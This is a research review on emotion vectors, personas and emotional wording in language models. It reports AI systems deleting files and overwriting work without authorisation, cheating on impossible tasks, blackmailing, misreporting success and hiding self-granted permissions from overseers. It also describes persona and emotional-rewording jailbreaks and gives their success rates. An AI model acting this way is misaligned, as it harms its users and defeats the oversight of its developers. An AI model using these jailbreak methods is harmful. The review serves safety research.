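The experiments on Claude Mythos Preview tested unauthorised actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had taken such actions, cut each transcript just before the damage, and had the model continue from there repeatedly. The experiments used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

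Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it more likely to take destructive actions and less likely to write out its reasoning first. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive action than before a pause to think in a similar session. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and consider the risks.

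"Calm" in one study and "peaceful" in the other are near-synonyms, but they may have had opposite effects because the studies measured different behaviours. In the blackmail scenario, Claude reasons its way towards a threat, whereas it tends to take destructive actions without much reflection. An emotion that shortens deliberation could plausibly reduce blackmail and increase accidental damage. The finding that less nervousness led to more blackmail fits the Mythos results well. But negative emotion doesn't always reduce harmful behaviour, since the "pain" vector that Tagliabue and colleagues tested in Qwen models increased harmful deletions.

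Non-emotional vectors can also have effects that their names don't suggest. When Anthropic strongly amplified an internal feature for "unsafe and risky code", Mythos Preview often stopped searching for passwords it had no right to use and refused to continue. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it internally represents those actions as transgressive.

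*Emotion steering moves cheat*, another LessWrong post, found a third pattern, though it is a much weaker study. It tested the small open model Gemma-2-2B on an impossible programming task after seven failed attempts and a threat of shutdown. Each scenario offered a different way to cheat. The table shows how often the model cheated, based on about 50 runs per figure.

| Way to cheat | Unsteered | Towards calm | Towards calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
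|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a false "verified" flag | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Report false success to a server | 56% | 55% | 43% | not tested |

Steering towards calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% in one scenario but lowered it to 4% and 0% in the other two. Calm alone never raised it at that strength, so confidence may explain the increase. With 50 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point rise is about 0 to 36 points. The falls are also hard to interpret, because a model can stop cheating simply because its output is broken. Doubling the desperation steering in Gemma 3 12B, for example, eliminated blackmail by making nearly all of its text incoherent.

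Another problem is that the two judge models agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. In a later run of the first scenario without steering, the cheating rate was 80% according to one judge and 33% according to the other. LessWrong's automated filter also rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by a language model. The post's results are a reason to test each task separately, but they don't establish that confidence makes models cheat.

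### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning internal representations of emotion concepts that lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They don't claim that it feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly overlap with the model's representations of these features. Steering with "desperate" would then work because it also makes the model represent itself as having few options left.

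Both accounts can explain most of the findings.

| Finding | If the vectors are functional emotions | If they reflect situations |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" rises with each failure and falls once a cheat passes | Desperation builds up and gives way to relief | The model runs out of options and then finds one |
| Steering towards "desperate" increases cheating | Desperation makes extreme measures more likely | The vector overlaps with "few options left" |
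| "Peaceful" increases destructive actions, while "paranoid" and "perfectionist" reduce them | Each emotion has its own effects, and the personality trait needs a separate explanation | Paranoia and perfectionism both suggest a setting that calls for care |
| "Satisfied" rises as Mythos Preview presents a false proof | The character believes it has succeeded | The model represents the work as finished |

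Peiris considers the situational account simpler because it explains every row with one mechanism. The third row is good evidence for it, since a personality trait and an emotion had the same effect. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more desperation should have produced visibly desperate text. But desperate people can act coolly, and can feel relieved about a wrong answer. Peiris also objects that the emotional account is hard to falsify because it can assign each behaviour its own emotion. The situational account has the same weakness, since it can assign each behaviour its own situation.

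The two accounts may not be fully separate either. In psychology's appraisal theories, emotions arise from how someone evaluates a situation, for example as unpleasant or as somebody else's doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for such evaluations with directions for emotions in Llama 3.2 1B. The two sets of directions matched in psychologically plausible ways, most strongly in the early layers and hardly at all by the last. A model might therefore represent a situation first and derive an emotion from it, and both could then influence its behaviour.

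A simpler possibility is that the vectors mostly reflect vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word in ordinary text. Averaging them over a story discards word order and involves no language model. The stories covered 12 emotions and were written by another model following Sofroniew and colleagues' instructions. The averaged vectors matched 41% to 51% of unseen stories to the right emotion, against about 8% for random guessing. Banning the word "desperate" from a story still leaves words such as "arrest" and "jobless", which often appear near it in ordinary text.

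Hollowell found a similar overlap within Gemma. At the input, before the model had processed any context, the vectors' correlation with human ratings was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. The arousal correlation rose to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the network.

So the orderly map of emotions inside a model doesn't favour either account, and Sofroniew and colleagues expected simpler methods to recover it. Word averages can't explain the Tylenol test, where the wording hardly changes, and Barenholtz accepts that they don't bear on the steering results. Steering shows that the vectors affect behaviour, but not that they do so *as emotions*. They might even work partly through vocabulary, as Sun and colleagues proposed for the effect of arousal on refusals.

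Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's vectors only change what it writes, as any other part of the context would, and so represent emotion concepts without functioning as emotions. The Mythos results partly counter this, because steering also changed how often the model deliberated before acting. The lack of a lasting state supports their argument more strongly, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whatever emotion is relevant at the moment. For safety, though, the vectors matter if they change behaviour, whether or not they count as emotions.

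### Tests that could separate the accounts

Peiris proposes looking at two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview concealed what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally found an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic analysed both using features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate program, had found in the model's activations. Features for concealment and manipulation were active, but Anthropic reported no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors turned out to be flat during the concealment, something else must have caused it.

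That result would show that emotion vectors miss some dangerous behaviour, but it wouldn't rule out desperation as a factor in cheating. Peiris also suggests checking whether features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. The order would be informative, though it wouldn't establish causation.

An intervention would be more decisive. Researchers could derive a direction for "no legitimate option left" from unemotional material, such as timetabling problems with no solution, and remove its overlap with the emotion vectors. They could also remove the situational part from the "desperate" vector, then steer with each remainder separately. Peiris would be right if only the situational remainder increased cheating, while the vectors would be more than a proxy if only the emotional remainder did.

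*Emotion steering moves cheat*, the Gemma-2-2B study, reports a rough version of half of this test. It uses a direction built from stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation, with any overlap with "calm" removed. In one scenario, the model cheated 20% of the time when steered away from authorisation, 65% without steering and 72% when steered towards it. A direction that represents circumstances can therefore change cheating without involving calm. However, this direction had no effect when cheating meant adding a false record to a database, and the calm and confident vectors, which barely overlap with it, also changed cheating. In this small model, both kinds of direction seem to affect cheating.

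### Pressure through text alone

Users can't steer a commercial model's activations, but ordinary text can activate the same vectors. Anthropic describes two cases from Mythos Preview, neither involving steering. In one, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The reading for the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and dropped when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. In the other, a broken software tool returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to get around it. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, the "desperate" reading built up gradually, and the model wrote code comments describing its attempts as desperate. Anthropic sometimes saw activation of these vectors rise before reward hacking.

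Tight limits on time or tokens can have a similar effect. The "desperate" vector spiked at the seven-minute deadline in the blackmail scenario, and Sofroniew and colleagues also saw it activate when Claude noticed it was running out of tokens in a long coding session. A user could create such conditions by setting a task that has no solution, either deliberately or, more likely, by accident. But these cases show only that the vector's activation and the behaviour occur together. Repeated failure also gives a model practical reasons to try something else, and it might cheat just as often if the vector stayed flat.

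*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) varied the text itself. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, attempted four impossible programming tasks and then received one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs for each message. Words that suggest a shortcut appeared in none of the answers after a calm message and in 11 of 20 after a "pressure" message. However, the pressure message also said that a shortcut would be acceptable, and it contained some of the counted phrases. Only three of the 20 programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

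Messages that applied pressure without explicitly permitting a shortcut had much less effect. Shortcut words appeared in three of 20 runs with urgency, two with threats and none with shaming. Urgency also changed the model's activations the most, by 41 units compared with 24 for the "pressure" message, so a large internal change didn't mean a large change in behaviour. Usman then steered along the pressure direction on four multiple-choice questions. This made a 2-billion-parameter model slightly more likely to choose a shortcut and the smaller model slightly less likely.

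Permission therefore explains Usman's main result better than emotion does. To show that emotional pressure from a user increases cheating, an experiment would have to keep the task, the facts and the permissions the same, change only the emotional wording, and measure both the vectors and the finished work.

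## Role prompts that weaken refusals

The simplest way for a user to change a model's persona is to ask it to play someone else. In three open models, roles written to suit a harmful request raised the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to between 65% and 89%. The aims and values in these roles probably caused most of the increase, and few experiments have changed only a role's emotions. In the experiment that came closest to doing so, models gave many more unsafe answers with an anxious persona than with a neutral one, while a warm persona had a small effect that differed between models.

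### From role-play to automated attacks

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users found that it would sometimes answer a question it normally refused if they first had it play a character who ignored the rules. Developers trained their models to resist the popular versions, and users wrote new ones. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated method in which a language model writes the roles. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatically evolved persona prompts cut refusal rates by 50% to 70%.

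Researchers can't tell from success rates like these whether leaving the Assistant persona is enough to weaken refusals, or whether the character the model plays instead also matters. To find out, they need a way to measure how far a role moves a model from the Assistant persona.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built such a measure from 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote five system prompts for each role and a set of 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model.

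A judge model sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it. The researchers dropped the last group and averaged the activations within each of the other two to get vectors for the role. They also collected answers to the same questions from each model speaking as itself.

In all three models, the role vectors differed most in how much the role resembled an assistant. Reviewers and consultants lay towards the assistant-like end of this dimension, and bards and ghosts towards the other. The order of the roles was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary Assistant lay only 3% of the range from the assistant-like end, but nearer the middle of the other main dimensions.

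The *Assistant Axis* turns this pattern into a measure by subtraction:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} r_k$$

The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and each *r* is the vector for one of the *R* fully played roles. The further an activation lies along *a*, the closer the current persona is to the Assistant.

Steering along the axis changes how completely a model adopts a role. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, its developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose.

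### Distance from the Assistant and the content of the role

To test jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of role prompts and questions from Shah and colleagues' collection, which covers 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the role prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone. A judge model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 answers.

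Steering the models towards the Assistant persona made harmful answers much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Activation capping, a proposed defence, builds on the drop in harmful answers.

Some of the questions are harmless on their own. One asks how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, and a boycott is a good answer. A model playing a violent extremist treats the same question as a request for sabotage, but without the role it may not have refused to answer. The jump from under 5% to over 65% therefore measures harmful answers accurately enough, but overstates how many refusals the roles removed.

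In another experiment, Lu and colleagues put the role and the harmful question in separate turns. The model first received one of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, then one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these shows that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

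Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. First replies close to the Assistant persona very rarely led to harmful answers. Leaving that persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character's values affect how often they occur.

A role can also strengthen refusals. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested a "Safety Monitor" persona, which raised the refusal rate for attacks in the JailbreakBench benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

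### How a persona can silence a refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) argues that a model with a compliant persona still computes a refusal, but that the persona stops the later layers from expressing it.

The researchers built a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold information. They added it to the activations at one of Llama-3.1-8B's later layers and tested the model on 313 harmful requests. They then removed the direction again at various points. The table shows how the answers changed.

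| Intervention in Llama | Refused | Judged harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

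Removing the persona at the layer where Zhong and Li added it simply undoes the intervention, so the recovery to 96.8% that they emphasise is less informative than the result of removing it two layers later. By then the persona had already affected two layers of processing, yet removing it still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the persona four layers later worked only half as well, presumably because its influence had spread to other parts of the activations. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona reduced refusals from 69.0% to 31.9% and removing it two layers later raised them to 75.7%.

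The "neither" column includes any answer that contains no stock refusal phrase and that neither of two classifiers judged harmful. Zhong and Li call these answers "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, which would mean that the persona made Llama's answers incoherent or off-topic more often than harmful. But some of them may be harmless replies or unusually worded refusals. Unsteered Qwen already gave such answers 25.9% of the time, and both steered models stayed coherent on all 50 harmless prompts. Either way, when nearly all refusals disappeared, at most 42% of the requests received harmful answers.

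In Llama, the cosine similarity between the persona direction and the refusal direction is only −0.18 (−1 would mean exact opposites). Zhong and Li therefore reject the explanation that adding the persona direction cancels the refusal signal simply by pointing away from it.

A toy calculation shows their reasoning. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0). A vector of length 1 with a cosine of −0.18 to it is (−0.18, 0.98). Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (5, 0), which has a refusal reading of 5. Adding a persona push of length 5 gives

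$$(5,\,0) + 5 \times (-0.18,\,0.98) = (4.1,\,4.9)$$

The push lowers the refusal reading by only 18%, from 5 to 4.1, because nearly all of the push goes in a direction unrelated to refusal. Each unit of push lowers the reading by 0.18, so cancelling the reading would take a push of length 5 / 0.18, or about 28. Llama's refusals fell by 98%, so cancellation looks too weak to explain the drop.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the drop in the refusal reading depends on the steering vector's length as well as its angle to the refusal direction. Zhong and Li report neither the length they used nor the refusal reading before steering. Even a modest drop could turn many refusals into compliance if most requests sit just above a threshold for refusal. A direct test would be to remove the persona vector's overlap with the refusal direction and steer with the remainder, which is still 98% as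 long as the original. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this with vectors for other traits, most of the effect on safety remained, which makes Zhong and Li's conclusion plausible.

Zhong and Li's other argument is weaker. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer, before the persona, left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it after the persona restored up to 65.5%. They infer that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal. But when the direction was added early, one classifier flagged 98.1% of the answers as unsafe, while a judge looking for harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The answers were apparently neither refusals nor useful help. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the combination may have disrupted the model in some other way, and they base their main claim on the removal tests.

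Role-play introduced through text seems harder to undo. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a role-play attack adds a persona component to a model's activations. In Falcon-Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design of most chat models, removing only this component left the attack's success rate at 79.5%. Removing it and strengthening the refusal direction lowered the rate to 17.5%. In Mistral-7B, a transformer, a similar combination lowered it only from 86% to 51%.

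The difference from Zhong and Li's result makes sense, because a role in the prompt stays there while the model writes. In the study, some answers opened with a refusal, then drifted back towards the harmful content as the model continued in character. The study also found that in transformers the persona component points somewhat towards refusal, so these role prompts can't work by cancelling refusal.

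### How much of this is emotional?

The compliant persona in Zhong and Li's safety test is an attitude to answering questions, not an emotion. Zhong and Li also built steering directions for eight traits with more emotional content, including nurturing, supportive, hostile and callous. Using these directions changed how hostile or emotionally attuned the text sounded, but they didn't test the traits on harmful requests.

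Lu and colleagues repeated their mapping with 240 traits and found calm and conscientious near the Assistant's end, and mercurial and bitter near the other. Llama's Assistant also resembled patient and supportive characters. If distance from the Assistant increases risk, such a test might find a bitter or volatile persona riskier than a calm or warm one.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, come closest to testing this. They wrote 25 system prompts based on the "Big Five" personality traits. Two of these traits, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) and agreeableness (warmth, kindness and trust), concern emotion directly. The team put about 380 harmful requests to four open models under each persona. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe.

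| Persona in the system prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Warm (high agreeableness) | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Cold (low agreeableness) | 11.3% | 20.8% | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 5.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Anxious (high neuroticism) | 31.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |

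With the anxious persona, the models gave between two and eleven times as many unsafe answers as with the neutral one. The warm persona did not make Llama or Gemma less safe, but it raised the share of unsafe answers from both Qwen models by six or seven percentage points. With 380 requests, chance is unlikely to explain that rise. Every model was less safe with the cold persona than with the warm one. These results broadly fit the prediction from the Assistant Axis, though the careless persona reduced safety at least as much as the anxious one, and carelessness isn't an emotion.

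Combining traits can weaken refusals more than any one of them does alone. A persona called "Calm Authority" was conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. None of those traits alone raised the rate of unsafe answers above 20% in any model, but together they produced rates between 37% and 48% in every model except Llama, where the rate was 14.7%. Perhaps the models associate that mixture with a confident expert who answers any question. A developer can't assume that a persona is safe because it is calm and kind.

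Two features of the study limit what it establishes about anxiety. Each description combined several adjectives, so the anxious persona also differed from the neutral one in other ways. The classifier was also unreliable, since 38% of the answers about violence that it labelled unsafe contained a refusal. It could plausibly have mislabelled agitated refusals more often than neutral ones. Someone would have to read the anxious persona's answers to know how many gave real help.

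When the researchers added five sample conversations to the prompt showing the persona in harmless situations, the anxious persona's rate fell to 7.0% in Llama and 0.7% in Gemma, but only to about 25% in the Qwen models. Two 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason before answering still gave unsafe answers an average of 21.5% and 23.3% of the time across ten system prompts, nine of them personas.

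Steering the same traits reversed the pattern in Llama. Although a system prompt describing an anxious character made the model less safe, steering it in the anxious direction led to only 8.7% unsafe answers, compared with 72.3% for the warm direction. Steering damaged Llama's safety under most personas, with an average of 61.8% unsafe answers, and the anxious direction was the only one of the five that pointed towards refusal. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that adding a fear or sadness vector made Llama refuse more.

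Li, Yang and colleagues also found that the activations produced by prompting a persona and by steering towards it had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to 0.20, compared with 0.83 to 0.92 for two ways of prompting the same persona. The reversal isn't a general rule. Across all 24 non-neutral personas in Llama, the rankings from prompting and steering had a weak negative correlation (−0.37, p = 0.07), and in the other three models, unsafe answers stayed below 12% when steering in either the warm or the anxious direction. The reversal is still a good reason not to use steering results to predict what a role prompt will do.

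Assigning a model any character may also reduce its refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a replication of classic psychology experiments, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a task psychologists use to study favouritism. The model sometimes declined, and how often depended on whether Bose had given it a one-sentence personality.

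| Persona | Refusals across four versions of the task |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0–23.8% |
| Warm and cooperative | 0.0–3.8% |
| Sceptical and independent | 1.9–4.4% |

The warm and sceptical personas were nearly opposite but weakened refusals by almost the same amount, so warmth can't be the explanation. When a simulated colleague made a costly request, however, the warm persona always agreed and the sceptical one almost never did. A model's tone can therefore strongly affect how easily it gives in to others without being the reason it stops refusing.

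However, dividing points is harmless, so the model was over-refusing and both personas improved its behaviour. Bose didn't test a persona with no personality, such as a bare name, which would show whether an identity alone reduces refusals. With harmful requests, it evidently doesn't always do so, since even the warm persona in *Persona Non Grata* left Llama and Gemma about as safe as before.

### The model's picture of the user

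A model's role often implies something about the user. A model told to be a novelist's research assistant will presumably take the user for a novelist, and may then read a question about poison more charitably. Experiments on role prompts rarely separate this effect from the effect of changing the model's own character.

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied the effect of the user's persona on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. They took 100 requests, nearly all of them harmful, and reworded them to be less blatant. The model answered, or began to answer, 39% of them. The researchers then placed about 100 statements by the user before each request, describing the user as, for example, curious, altruistic or selfish.

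Most of the antisocial descriptions of the user made the model answer less often. Of the four flattering descriptions, only "curious" significantly increased how often it answered, while "altruistic" and "law-abiding" had no clear benefit. The descriptions also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers suspect that the model treated users' claims of virtue as suspicious, though it might respond that way to any hundred lines of self-description before a question.

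Changing the model's internal representation of the user worked better. Steering that representation away from "selfish" raised the share of answered requests to 52%. The researchers used another tool to put the model's interpretation of a request into words, and some of these edits made that interpretation more innocent, which supports the idea that the model was judging the user's motives. Differences of this size are uncertain, though, because human raters agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful (0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

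The result still resembles a later finding by Holmov and colleagues that newer models refused less when their perception of the user's intent was changed. Both results required access to the model's internals. Llama 2 usually still refused users who only typed a favourable self-description.

### Commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models and put the persona in the system prompt, which someone using a chatbot's website usually can't edit.

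*PersonaHate* (2026), a study meant to generate examples for research on hate speech, provides some evidence from commercial models. It compared direct requests for hateful text with requests that included one of 100 personas, using 3,400 prompts per model in each condition.

| Model | Refusals of direct requests | Refusals with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 79.9% |
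| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0% | 87.7% |

A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method can miss refusals made in character, so refusals may have fallen by less than the counts suggest. The personas also weren't chosen for their emotions.

All three are older, cheaper models. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 frontier models and found that some of them drift from their usual identity and manner of speaking during long coding sessions, but this drift isn't a measure of refusal. None of these studies measures how much role prompts weaken refusals in the leading models of late 2026. The falls in *PersonaHate* range from 12 to 67 percentage points, too wide a range to support a guess about those models.

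## Emotional language in the user's request

Writing a frightened or pleading message is the easiest way for ordinary users to pressure a chatbot. Experiments on the effects of such messages have produced conflicting results. In one closely matched comparison, distress in the request made two open models refuse more harmless requests but barely changed how often they refused harmful ones. Other studies report that fear, stress or affection raised the rate of harmful answers, in one case by 57 percentage points. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers changed the wording and counted the results. Emotion alone seems to have little effect on how models respond to plainly harmful requests.

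### Distress and harmless requests

Miao and colleagues wrote two short openings for each of 512 requests, half of them harmful. One opening expressed distress and the other calm, but both had the same structure, and the request itself stayed the same. On a five-point scale, a human and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points more distressed than the calm ones. In a sample of 64 pairs, neither rater found that the opening had changed what the user was asking for.

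The team used half the requests to develop a correction method and tested refusals on the other 256. With the distressed opening, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 18.23% to 21.35%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.73% to 22.92%. These percentages average the rates for three sources of requests. In total, Llama refused three more of the 128 harmless requests, which could easily be chance, and Qwen refused 19 more.

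The program that counted these refusals searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count an answer as a refusal even if the answer sympathised with the user and then gave full help. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also had a judge sort the answers to distressed requests by whether they gave real help. The table compares the two counts. Its last row comes from a further test, in which Qwen rewrote the requests so that the distress was part of the request itself.

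| Harmless requests | Llama: flagged as refused | Llama: no real help | Qwen: flagged as refused | Qwen: no real help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm opening (128) | 22 | not reported | 8 | not reported |
| Distressed opening (128) | 25 | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Distress woven into the request (124) | 9 | 41 | 7 | 38 |

At least nine of the 27 Qwen responses flagged as refusals after a distressed opening did answer the question. If all eight flagged after a calm opening were real refusals, and Qwen answered every other calm request, then distress led to about ten more unanswered requests out of 128, roughly half the reported increase.

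When the distress was part of the request itself, far fewer replies were flagged as refusals, but more requests went unanswered. Llama gave 34 replies and Qwen 36 that acknowledged the user's feelings but didn't address the question, compared with five and ten when the distress came in a separate opening. Counting stock phrases would therefore make the models look more helpful, even though more than a quarter of users would have received comfort instead of an answer. People in distress often ask about medicines or emergencies, where an unanswered question can do harm.

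Distressed language barely changed how the models responded to harmful requests. Neither model gave substantive help with any of the 128 requests when the opening was calm. When the opening was distressed, Llama still helped with none and Qwen helped with one. However, a result of zero out of 128 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, so the test could have missed a small effect.

### Distress should be high in arousal

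These results fit badly with the steering experiments, in which raising arousal lowered refusals. Miao and colleagues chose distress because it is both unpleasant and intense. If intensity makes a model more compliant, their distressed users should have received fewer refusals.

Sun and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They placed 15 sentences about misfortunes, such as bereavement or the loss of a home, before their test requests. All 15 shifted the activations towards lower valence and also *lower* arousal, and the sentence with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. On this account, the model represents bad news as closer to sadness than to alarm, and the increase in refusals is what we would expect from steering.

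Sun and colleagues don't say whether the 30% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, or which requests it covers. It can't cover only the harmful requests in HarmBench, because all three of their models already refused at least 86.5% of those, and a 30% rise of either kind would put the refusal rate above 100%. Much of the increase was therefore probably over-refusal, as in Miao and colleagues' experiment.

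Valence may also matter more than the arousal results suggest. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) set valence and arousal on numerical scales and compared each setting with neutral. Lowering valence cut the probability of unsafe output by 52.7%, while lowering arousal by the same number of steps cut it by 21.7%. Distress is both unpleasant and intense, so if unpleasantness makes a model cautious and intensity makes it compliant, the two effects would oppose each other, and the net effect could be more caution. However, arousal had the stronger and more regular effect in Sun and colleagues' own steering tests.

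Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so it would be easy to test this directly by measuring where the distressed openings fall on the arousal axis. If they raise both arousal and refusals, the steering result doesn't carry over to text. The axis doesn't track what people mean by intensity if the openings lower arousal instead.

### Stress stories

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They put a short first-person story in the system prompt and then sent one of 520 plainly harmful requests. Five stories were stressful (about combat or a hurricane, for example), six were relaxing, and two were neutral. They tested ten models and scored the answers with a classifier that counted only clear harmful compliance.

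| Story in the system prompt | Answers | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 2.61% |

The paper correctly reports that harmful answers were 65.2% more common with stressful stories than with neutral ones, but this amounts to about ten extra harmful answers per thousand. The relaxing stories made no difference, so neither a first-person story nor emotional content in general explains the rise.

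The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B's rate tripled from 1.25% to 3.77%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6.44% to 8.69%. The rates for Mistral Medium 3.1, Command R7B and Gemini 3 Flash also rose significantly, by roughly one percentage point each. The changes in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were 0.23 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and Phi-4's rate didn't change.

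Stress may not be the cause. Most of the stressful stories involved violence or danger, while the neutral ones were about a legislature and a vacuum cleaner. A violent setting could make a request about violence seem part of the story, regardless of the characters' emotions. Testing a frightening story without violence, or a violent one told calmly, would help separate the effects of stress and violence. The statistics also treat every answer as independent, although the same 520 requests were used with every story. With only two neutral stories, one unusual story could shift the comparison.

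The stories were in the system prompt, so the experiment is closer to a business describing an emergency or a crisis line in its standing instructions than to a frightened customer writing to the model.

### Requests rewritten in an emotional style

The largest effects come from studies that reworded the harmful request itself. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections in 11 styles, including fearful, desperate, angry, compassionate and flattering. They made one set of rewrites with fixed templates and had GPT-4.1 write a second, more natural set. They then tested 16 models and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

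With the natural rewrites, the rate of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 64.5% in Llama-3.2-3B, from 10.5% to 63.0% in Llama-3.3-70B and from 9.0% to 28.0% in GPT-4o mini. Each rate appears to include every request for which *any* of the 11 styles produced an unsafe answer, since the paper's rates for single styles are far lower.

Trying 11 versions raises the success rate even if style has no effect at all. Suppose each rewording has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe answer, whatever its tone, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of 11 succeeds is

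$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{11} \approx 0.43$$

If a request has a 5% chance of succeeding, at least one of 11 independent attempts will succeed about 43% of the time, even if emotional language has no effect. Attempts in a real test aren't independent, so the increase would be smaller, but a fair control would still compare 11 emotional versions with 11 neutral ones.

The rates for single styles don't have this problem. The table's rate for the original wording is the average of the 16 models' published results.

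| Wording | Unsafe answers, MultiJail | Unsafe answers, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 4.4% |

If both sets of figures cover the same models and requests, the three most effective styles raised the rate of unsafe answers by only two or three percentage points. Desperate pleading and anger lowered it. On HarmBench, fear was nearly three times as effective as desperation, though both are forms of distress, and curiosity, which is hardly an emotional appeal, was the most effective style.

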